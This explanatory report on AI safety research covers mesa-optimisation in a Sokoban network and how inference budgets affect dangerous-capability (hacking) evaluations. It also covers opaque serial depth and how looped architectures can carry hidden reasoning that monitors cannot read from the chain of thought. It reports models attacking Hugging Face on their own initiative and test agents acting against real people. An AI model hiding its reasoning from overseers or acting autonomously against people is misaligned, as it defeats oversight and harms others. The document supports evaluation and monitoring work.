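AI safety researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They worry that this goal may differ from the one the developers trained the system on. The 2025 study presents the Sokoban network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist, and identifies a small difference between the network's goal and its training reward.

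The reward penalises every move, so it favours short routes, but nothing in the path channels measures a route's length. The researchers set the starting state to contain two partial routes to a target, one 13 squares long and one seven, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, it chose the short one. The network tends to take whichever route it completes first. In ordinary play that is usually the shorter route, so the network appears to minimise length. Similarly, the maze network's dead-end filling coincided with finding the shortest path.

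Whether this makes the network an optimiser depends on the definition. The 2024 study looked for several complete plans with a value attached to each and found none, though its authors had low confidence in this result. The later work found fragments of paths that compete locally, and its authors liken activation strength to a value estimate. Nobody has found a separate component that holds the goal "boxes on targets". The goal seems implicit in where paths start, how they grow and which ones win. An overseer could read the agent's next pushes from the path channels, but would need to understand the kernels to predict which route it would choose in an unusual situation.

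### Why the result may not carry over to language-model agents

Sokoban is an unusually favourable case for this kind of research. The whole board is visible, the rules never change, and each square has its own place in the network's state. The researchers could guess in advance that the plan would consist of directions on squares. A language-model agent fixing software has no such layout, and nobody has a complete list of the steps its plans might contain. According to *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026), the main way to give such agents more computation has been to let them write out their reasoning, which the Sokoban network cannot do.

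Some of the findings extend to other networks. The 2025 study found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random seeds. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz et al., 2026) tested a different recurrent design on 31 tasks, including puzzles and simulated robot control. More iterations per action generally improved performance, but the gains were small in some navigation tasks and often peaked at five iterations in the grid puzzles.

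Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained a looped transformer, which is closer to the architecture of language models, to play Sokoban. It keeps no memory between moves, and on each move it loops until its choice of action stops changing, up to 16 times. A probe could identify the next push of an optimal solution 50% of the time after one loop and 75% after 16. For the sixteenth push ahead, accuracy rose only from 27% to 30%, so the extra loops mostly improved the early part of the plan. The probe was a small attention network that read the entire state, so its success is weaker evidence of an explicit plan than the success of a classifier that sees only one square.

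In levels it solved, the looped transformer used about six loops when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes remaining. An observer could not tell from longer computation alone whether an agent was making progress on a plan.

Even for DRC(3,3), the explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know what determines when the network leaves one box and continues with another. Moving the agent one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network selects, even when the difference seems irrelevant.

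## Measuring capability as a curve over inference budget

The Sokoban agent solved more levels when it had time to compute before its first move, and language-model agents also solve more tasks with larger inference budgets. A capability curve gives the share of tasks that a system solves at each budget. An ordinary test measures one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising at that point, the score is a lower bound on what the system can do, because some failed attempts would have succeeded with more tokens.

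METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, lists several ways to reduce the curve to one number. A tester can report the score at a fixed budget, the score at which the curve levels off, or the budget a system needs to reach a fixed score. The fixed-budget score is enough if the curve flattens early. If the curve keeps rising, no levelling-off score exists.

### Hacking tasks that took more than 10 million tokens

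The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence of this problem in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* covers tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a compaction tool that let the models keep track of more of their history within that limit.

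Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more than older ones. According to AISI, many earlier models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from failures, so a larger budget mostly raised costs without improving their results.

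AISI tested only hacking tasks, with enough attempts to show the effect but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also could not measure how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

### A wider test on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute then ran a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. TerminalBench tests models on command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro on changes to real software, FrontierMath on expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam on expert questions from many fields. HealthBench tests them on medical conversations, using scoring criteria that physicians wrote.

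The study also reused earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. Ten models had attempted 71 separate hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. The study covers twelve models in all.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, and three features of the set-up let it use a large budget:

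- When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model wrote.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A second language model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.
- In half of the attempts the model learned after each answer whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other half it learned only that the answer had been saved.

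The next table compares the score at each benchmark's usual token limit with the score at the study's higher limit. Gains are averaged over the six models and given in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain with feedback | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.2 | 1.3 |
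| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K | 5M | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16K | 10M | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because their usual token limits are already high, and most of the improvement happens below them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

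The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems. A gain of 12 points is about one and a half problems per model, and the gains varied widely between models.

Many curves were still rising at the study's limits, including those of all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the separate hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, the curves of two of the five models had levelled off. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps. The meaning of a flat curve therefore depends on the score at which it levels off.

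### Older and newer models

The newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues examined individual tasks, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice. Each generation had more tasks within reach than the last on all six benchmarks they analysed, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the hacking tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six.

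Most of the progress was thus in what the models could do at all, and a low token limit obscures this kind of progress. If a new model needs 30 million tokens to solve a task that its predecessor can't solve with any number, both fail at a limit of 10 million.

However, AISI mentions in a footnote that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. It does not name the tasks. A developer can't assume that a new model is at least as capable as the old one at every dangerous task, or that a lower score on one such task means the model is safer overall.

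### Time horizons at different budgets

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete with a given probability, which AISI usually sets at 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

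The limit of 2.5 million tokens is deliberately low, because without it the best models solve nearly all the tasks, leaving too few failures to calculate a horizon. A constant limit also keeps models comparable over time, but it cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens with which any agent succeeded rose with the time the task takes a person. AISI gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Its fitted curves are less steep, with exponents of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

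Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens changed the horizons and their apparent growth. The growth rates in the table come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, and the other figures are AISI's.

| | 2.5M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
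| Best current models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time for the horizon to double | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |

AISI describes the trend at 50 million tokens as about 60% steeper than at the lower limit. A horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 50 days grows almost 160-fold. The lower limit makes progress look slower because newer models gain more from the tokens beyond it.

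These estimates are rough and cover only models released over the past year. AISI's earlier estimate, also at 2.5 million tokens, was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In May the longest task in the set took about 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the tasks. Lyptus Research estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, in a study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's latest horizon, about three hours at 50% success, used a budget of two million tokens, so it does not test the high-budget result.

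Longer horizons also do not mean that AI systems need more compute for tasks of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks, which need more compute anyway. A capability curve for a fixed set of tasks measures the effect of using more compute on the same tasks.

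### What cheaper runs can predict

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if at least 20% of its attempts at 40 hacking tasks succeed. The model attempts each task five times, for 200 attempts in all, and testers stop each attempt at 10 million tokens.

| Tokens used | 2.5M | 5M | 10M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 16 (8%) | 22 (11%) | 28 (14%) | not yet tested |

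At 10 million tokens the model is well below the threshold. But each doubling of the token budget has added three percentage points to its success rate, and going from 10 to 100 million takes 3.3 doublings. If the trend continues, the success rate will pass the 20% threshold at 40 million tokens and reach 24% at 100 million. If the testers then run the longer attempts and measure 24%, the model will have crossed the threshold without any change to its parameters.

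The shorter runs showed that the curve was still rising, since 12 attempts succeeded between 2.5 and 10 million tokens. This is enough to reject 14% as the model's limit, but not to establish the projected 24% at 100 million. Even if the trend is exactly a straight line, chance variation in 200 attempts leaves a 95% range of about 15–33% for that result. The true uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The curve may also flatten if the model has already solved everything within its reach, or jump if several tasks that each need 50 million tokens become solvable at once.

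*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) shows why an agent's success rate is harder to predict on a single task than on average across tasks. On any one task, successful attempts tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate is low up to some budget and then climbs steeply. That budget varies from task to task, so the average over many tasks looks smooth.

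*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) contains an extreme case. An agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs, because it typically used up its budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens it passed 32 of 62. Extending a line through the results from smaller budgets would have predicted almost no success at 230,000.

Short runs are more useful for comparing models. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations using 20 runs stopped at one million tokens, while the full test takes 535 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. They could not predict well which new tasks a new model would solve.

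Such a change can be large. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. A success rate of zero gives no slope to extrapolate. For a single task, five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

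Testers can use runs with small inference budgets to rank models and decide which ones need longer tests, but these runs cannot show that a model is safe if its capability is still rising as the budget grows.

### Why the largest budget need not give the highest score

In McFadyen and colleagues' main curves, a task counts as solved once any submitted answer is right, so the score can't fall as the budget grows. A user who sees only the last answer may do worse than the curves show. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop.

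Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy directly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks built to show this. Some are simple counting questions with irrelevant details, which distracted Claude models more the longer they reasoned. Running too many loops can also lower accuracy, as it did in the larger Ouro Thinking model.

A single long attempt may also be a poor use of a large budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, such as fitting shapes into the smallest space, where an agent can always improve its solution. It compared solutions using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in total tokens. In their long attempts, the agents often gained points faster than that at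 first, but eventually more slowly.

On one packing problem, the agent Kimi Code fell below the 400-point rate after 38 million tokens, which suggested dividing 100 million tokens among three separate attempts. The best of the three rated 264 points above one long attempt and 355 above the best of ten short ones, so it should win about 82% of comparisons with the former and 89% with the latter. A single long attempt may do worse because an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon.

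Restarting several times can succeed more often than one long attempt at the same cost. Suppose a short attempt costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long one costs $5 and succeeds 60% of the time. Five independent short attempts also cost $5, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), repeated sampling likewise beat a longer agent run at equal cost.

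The best way to divide an inference budget among attempts depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting one large budget into ten smaller attempts. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse with the split.

Agents also sometimes leave part of their budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents spent less than half of the money they were given for tokens, and one of them finished seven hours before its deadline. A tester should therefore record how much computation each attempt used as well as how much it was allowed.

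### Varying loop count and token budget together

An ordinary language model has one capability curve for each way of running it, but a looped model with an adjustable loop count has a surface, because the user can raise the number of loops per token, the number of tokens, or both. If the effect of one depends on the other, evaluators need to test them together.

In the Ouro results, extra loops did far more damage to long chains of thought than to short answers. This suggests that the right loop count for short answers may be wrong for a task that takes millions of tokens.

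The next table shows an invented model's success rates in percent on a set of dangerous tasks. The model's default setting is four loops and 10 million tokens, and the danger threshold is 30%.

| Loops | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| 16 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

Raising only the tokens gives a score of at most 20%, and raising only the loops gives at most 19%. Adding both gains to the default score gives 27%, still below the threshold. The model crosses the threshold only with eight loops and 100 million tokens together. The setting that uses the most compute, in the bottom right corner, looks safe.

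A test protocol for looped models follows from this:

- Choose loop counts below, at and well above the default, such as half, one, two and four times, and include the largest count used in training. Choose token budgets that rise in equal ratios to the largest that a serious user could afford.
- Run every combination with the same tasks, tools, compaction and rules for submitting answers, and make several attempts at each task.
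- Look for a plateau in both directions. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. If the best result lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
- Publish the whole grid, with the number of attempts and the uncertainty in each cell, and give the cost of each cell as well as its token count. At eight loops, a token takes about twice as much looped computation as at four.

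Testers can measure several token budgets with one long run, because it shows whether the agent would have succeeded by 1, 10 or 100 million tokens. Each loop count needs new runs, because a different count can change the first token and everything after it.

*OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, notes that if results for every budget are read from the same recorded runs, the curve shows when those runs succeeded, not what an agent would do if it had to work within each budget. An agent that knows it has only a million tokens may choose a quicker method. METR recommends telling agents their budget, though it is unclear how much this changes their behavior. A few separate runs at smaller limits would show whether a tighter budget changes how a given model works.

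A plateau across widely spaced loop counts is also weak evidence that performance has peaked, because the useful range can be narrow. A model that fails at four and sixteen loops may succeed at eight. Testers should add points around the best setting before concluding that it has. If the model stops looping automatically, they should test that default and then override it where a user could. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, outside testers need the developer to give them control over the loop count or guarantee that no customer will have it.

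### Cost, likely attackers and the effect of feedback

A single attempt costs little for anyone planning a serious attack. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Tests cost more because they need many tasks and repeats. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Running them all at half, one, two and four times the default number of loops would cost about $27,000 in total, if cost rises in proportion to the number of loops. The developer of a leading model can easily afford this, but a small research group may not be able to.

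Irregular proposed cost per success as a guide to how far to raise the inference budget. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, so a $10 attempt with a 20% success rate costs $50 per success. It is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large budgets, where the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Token price is a poor substitute for this measure. In the *OpenRUA* tests, the model with the lowest token prices cost $93.30 per success, while two others cost $18.90 and $11.20.

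The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is not a safe upper limit for a test, because an attacker who needs to break into one particular network may pay for an inefficient attempt. The upper limit should depend on whom the tester is worried about, since a criminal group can spend far more than an amateur. It should also account for falling prices and for attackers who have downloaded the model, whose spending nobody can cap. However, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns across several benchmarks, so at some point spending more adds little capability. A later section discusses proposals to write test budgets into law and company policy.

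Testing dangerous abilities also carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people. The institute tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most testing. A longer run gives an agent more opportunities for such actions, so tests with larger budgets need closer supervision.

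Another objection is that feedback and repeated answers inflate the scores. A model that submits dozens of answers to an exam question, and is told each time whether it was right, has help that few real users could give it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam support this objection. Answers after the first added 25 points to the score with feedback and only 9 without it. Even without feedback, a question counted as correct if any of the answers was right, although a user would not know which one to pick.

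A test with instant feedback would overstate what most users could achieve on a task whose result takes weeks to check, such as a laboratory procedure. This concern applies less to FrontierMath, where the gain from a larger budget was nearly the same with and without feedback. It also applies less to hacking, where attackers get feedback from the target itself. They can see whether a password works or a file opens, and can try again.

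Testers can report two curves, one where the model gets feedback and receives credit for any correct answer, and a lower one where it gets no feedback and only its final answer counts. Someone with no way to check answers should expect results closer to the lower curve, though perhaps somewhat above it. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model that chose among the submitted answers made up much of the difference in accuracy on some benchmarks.

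## How much reasoning can happen without being written down

A larger inference budget lets an agent do more, and if the agent spends it on written reasoning, an overseer also has more to read. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators had few ways to reconstruct what had happened other than reading the models' chains of thought. Such records are useful only if they contain the important reasoning, which depends partly on how much a model can work out between one written token and the next.

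### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gave the main argument for expecting a readable record of a model's reasoning. When an ordinary transformer computes its fifth layer for a new token, attention can use stored records of earlier tokens, but only records of what the first four layers produced. Information that passes from one token to a later one therefore also moves up the network. The top layer's output can return to the bottom only as a written token, so a model with 12 layers can do at most 12 layers of work, each building on the last, before some result has to appear in the text.

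A token can also carry far less information than the internal state behind it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token chosen from a vocabulary of V options carries at most log₂ V bits. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, that limit is 18 bits, while the internal state consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

If a task has more dependent steps than fit into one pass, the model must therefore use text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because the model learned to write from human writing. They also think that many of the most serious harms, such as sabotaging research or secretly copying the model's own parameters to another computer, require long planning. Complexity theory offers some support. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah point out in *Quantifying the Necessity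 of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that, if widely believed conjectures hold, circuits with few sequential steps cannot solve every instance of a standard planning problem.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the architectural argument. A model could give its words private meanings, or write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part within single passes. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all, especially once people trust models with important tasks. The argument also covers only the reasoning that a model has to write down. Models write out much reasoning that they could do without text, but this is a habit that training can remove.

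Looping reduces how much reasoning a model has to write down. If a model runs its 12 layers four times, it can do 48 layers of sequential computation between tokens, so a calculation that would have needed three written intermediate results may need none. A fixed loop count still limits this computation, so longer tasks still require some reasoning in text. "Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning," the 2025 paper that introduced Huginn, warned that architectures like Huginn's might not need to write out their reasoning.

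### Counting the hidden steps

Layers are a rough unit because designs differ in what one layer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes one or two numbers and returns one. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but has a depth of 10, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on.

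Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation path between points where a person can read an intermediate result, such as the written tokens. The path runs through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. The size limit rules out a giant table listing the answer to every possible input. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so published figures are upper bounds.

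Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds on depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Models with more parameters do not always have higher bounds. The team's automatic calculator gave 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter version, but only 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter model that uses a small share of its parameters on each token.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, let each operation be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. Figures are therefore comparable only under the same rules. For an ordinary transformer, they give the approximation

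depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer.

A small transformer with 12 layers, 1,024 numbers per token and room for 4,096 tokens has a depth of 4 × 10 + 12 + 17 = 69 per layer, so one pass has a depth of 12 × 69 = 828. The table compares it with two variants. One runs the same 12 layers four times per token and keeps separate records for each loop. The other, Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, combines each new token with the final internal state that produced it and feeds the result into the bottom layer.

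| Model | After 1 token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 828 | 828 | 828 |
| Same layers looped four times | 3,312 | 3,312 | 3,312 |
| Final state fed into the next token | 828 | 82,800 | 828,000 |

In the first two rows, every written token interrupts the hidden path, while in the third the path continues alongside the text. Wang and colleagues stress that this feedback does not make the total computation deeper in theory, since 1,000 tokens take 12,000 sequential layer steps either way. But in the ordinary model, any information that returns to the bottom layer has to fit into a token.

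The figure of 828,000 is the architecture's upper limit, and the model may use much less. Wang and colleagues trained their model with at most three passes, which teaches it to use the feedback over only two token steps. Its state stayed stable over 1,000 passes, but that does not show that it can carry out a 1,000-step calculation. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback, but Raschka notes that this effect disappeared after tuning. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), other researchers extend the idea by letting the layers also read the outputs of deeper layers from the previous token.

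The result also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that definition to the analyst. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people can understand, and if developers have not added symbols without a human meaning or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for internal states. By this definition, readable tokens stay readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it garbles the text. A company can therefore calculate the depth before training, but a low figure does not guarantee that the reasoning will be legible. A later section discusses whether companies should have to publish the figure.

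The measure can also overstate the risk. In the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeated rescaling of groups of 16 numbers accounts for 12,200 of the depth. This rescaling involves no learned parameters and could not hide any planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

They estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Running the whole stack twice doubles the depth immediately. But nobody knows how much depth a model would need to plan something dangerous without writing out its reasoning, and depth does not translate directly into ability. In the tests of Huginn described earlier, additional loops did not make up for missing written reasoning.

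### When the hidden computation grows with the text

The constant figure for the looped model depends on how the model stores its key-value cache, which is its record of earlier tokens. If each loop has its own cache, the first loop on a new token reads only what the first loop wrote for earlier tokens. Separate caches use a lot of memory, so some designs share one cache between loops. If sharing lets the first loop read what the last loop wrote, information returns to the start of the computation without passing through a token.

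If the 12-layer model with four loops keeps only the last loop's records, the first loop on each new token can continue from the last loop on the previous one, so every token adds up to 36 layers to the hidden path. After 1,000 tokens, the path can be 36,012 layers long, which gives an opaque serial depth of about 2.5 million instead of 3,312. The model has to keep producing tokens to extend the computation, but they need not reveal anything about it and could be just a row of dots. Such a model is an exception to Korbak and colleagues' statement that only the chain of thought can carry information from later layers to earlier ones, and limiting its loops per token does not limit how long its hidden reasoning can get.

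Huginn has an optional version of this, in which Geiping and colleagues give the model k cache slots and loop i reads and writes slot i mod k. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites the record of loop 1, so the first loop on the next token reads what loop 17 wrote. If the model runs 32 loops, each token can add 16 loops to the hidden path. Even with four slots, Huginn scored no worse on a conversation test. Another option carries hidden work forward directly by starting each token's computation from the previous token's final state.

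Ouro keeps a separate cache for each loop by default, but it can write its answer using only the last loop's records. Zhu and colleagues also tried averaging the records from all four loops. Both methods make the hidden path possible. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from 82.4% to 80.4% with the last loop's records and to 78.5% with the average. *LoopKV* (2026) reports that such sharing reduces Ouro's accuracy over long outputs, where the path would be longest. The path cannot form while the model reads a prompt, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and, as *LoopCache* (2026) explains, the last loop's records do not yet exist when the first loop needs them.

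Ouro was not trained with shared records, so its results are weak evidence about models that were. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) describes Kirsch's looped transformer, in which every looped layer reads what the last looped layer wrote in the final loop, with extra training to make this work.

The problem does not arise when later loops read the first loop's records, as in Mixture-of-Recursions and the Parallel Loop Transformer, because results from later loops cannot return to the first loop. In the models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), each later loop also reads a short window of its own records, which does not let those results return to the first loop either.

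| What the loops read | Examples | Can the hidden path grow with the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records for each loop | Ouro by default, Nanbeige4.2-3B | No |
| The first loop's records | Mixture-of-Recursions, Parallel Loop Transformer | No |
| The last loop's records, or an average | Ouro's memory-saving options, Kirsch's model | Yes |
| Slots that later loops overwrite | Huginn's shared cache | Yes, if there are more loops than slots |

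A developer can therefore save memory without opening the hidden path, but has to train the model to reuse the first loop's cache. When Zhu and colleagues made Ouro reuse that cache, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to 19%. But models trained with a shared first-loop cache did better than looped models with separate caches, at sizes from 150 million to one billion parameters.

### What is known about Astra

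The Information reported on 1 September 2026, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to the same statement. Pachocki also described chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

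OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra loops, how many loops it used in training, how many it could run, or whether its loops share a cache. The stated depth could also refer to either one token or a whole answer. Only the second reading would rule out a hidden path that grows with the text, because such a path would exceed twice GPT-4's depth within a few tokens.

GPT-4 is also an awkward reference point because OpenAI never published its architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit the statement.

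Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Their joint paper argues that planning to deceive an overseer probably takes many dependent steps, and that a model that can take them internally may more easily stop writing down incriminating thoughts. It adds that methods for reading internal states will probably be a poor substitute for text, at least for now. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said publicly that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, according to Kahn.

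People on both sides of this dispute once agreed that monitorable chains of thought were worth protecting. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people from each side co-wrote the 2025 warning by Korbak and colleagues. Pachocki and Greenblatt were both co-authors. The paper suggested that developers document a decision to use an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought.

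Greenblatt's judgement was conditional on the report and came before Pachocki's statement. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4 over a whole answer, it still has to write out long reasoning, so the immediate loss is much smaller than suggested by "neuralese", a common name for unreadable internal reasoning. OpenAI's tests found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's (see the next section), but they do not show that looping is the cause.

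### Whether loops differ from layers

Raschka doubts that looping contributes much to hiding a model's reasoning. A model that runs its layers twice, like Nanbeige4.2-3B, takes about as much computation per token as one with twice as many different layers, and developers have long added layers without causing similar alarm. Raschka also doesn't take shorter chains of thought as evidence of concealment. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and few people conclude that Sol is much harder to interpret. A more capable model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct.

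Twelve layers looped four times have the same opaque serial depth as 48 different layers of the same kind, provided each loop keeps its own cache.

Critics reply that a loop count is easier to raise later than a layer count. A company could release a model with two loops and add more when a competitor overtakes it, whereas adding ordinary layers means training a new model or substantially changing the old one. Sheffield and colleagues similarly argue that a looped model may start out no deeper than an ordinary one, but its developer can scale it to be much deeper. Developers also have a commercial incentive to use loops. Raschka cites a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, which estimated that looping reduces the training computation needed for a given prediction error by about 7–18% in models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

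How far this reply applies depends on how the model was trained. Huginn was trained with widely varying loop counts and works at many of them, but Ouro generally does worse beyond its trained loop count. Running more loops in a model like Ouro adds hidden depth but not ability, unless the developer trains it further. For Astra, the number of loops used in training therefore matters as much as the number OpenAI runs today.

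Loops can also be added to an ordinary model after it has been trained. The UpLoop method described earlier did this with modest fine-tuning. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) does it without further training, by repeating some of the model's layers while it writes. This method can store each token's record from before or after the repeated passes. If it stores the record from after them, later tokens can start from the result of those passes, so an ordinary downloaded model can also acquire a hidden path that grows with the text.

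## Tests of whether written reasoning still reveals what drives a model

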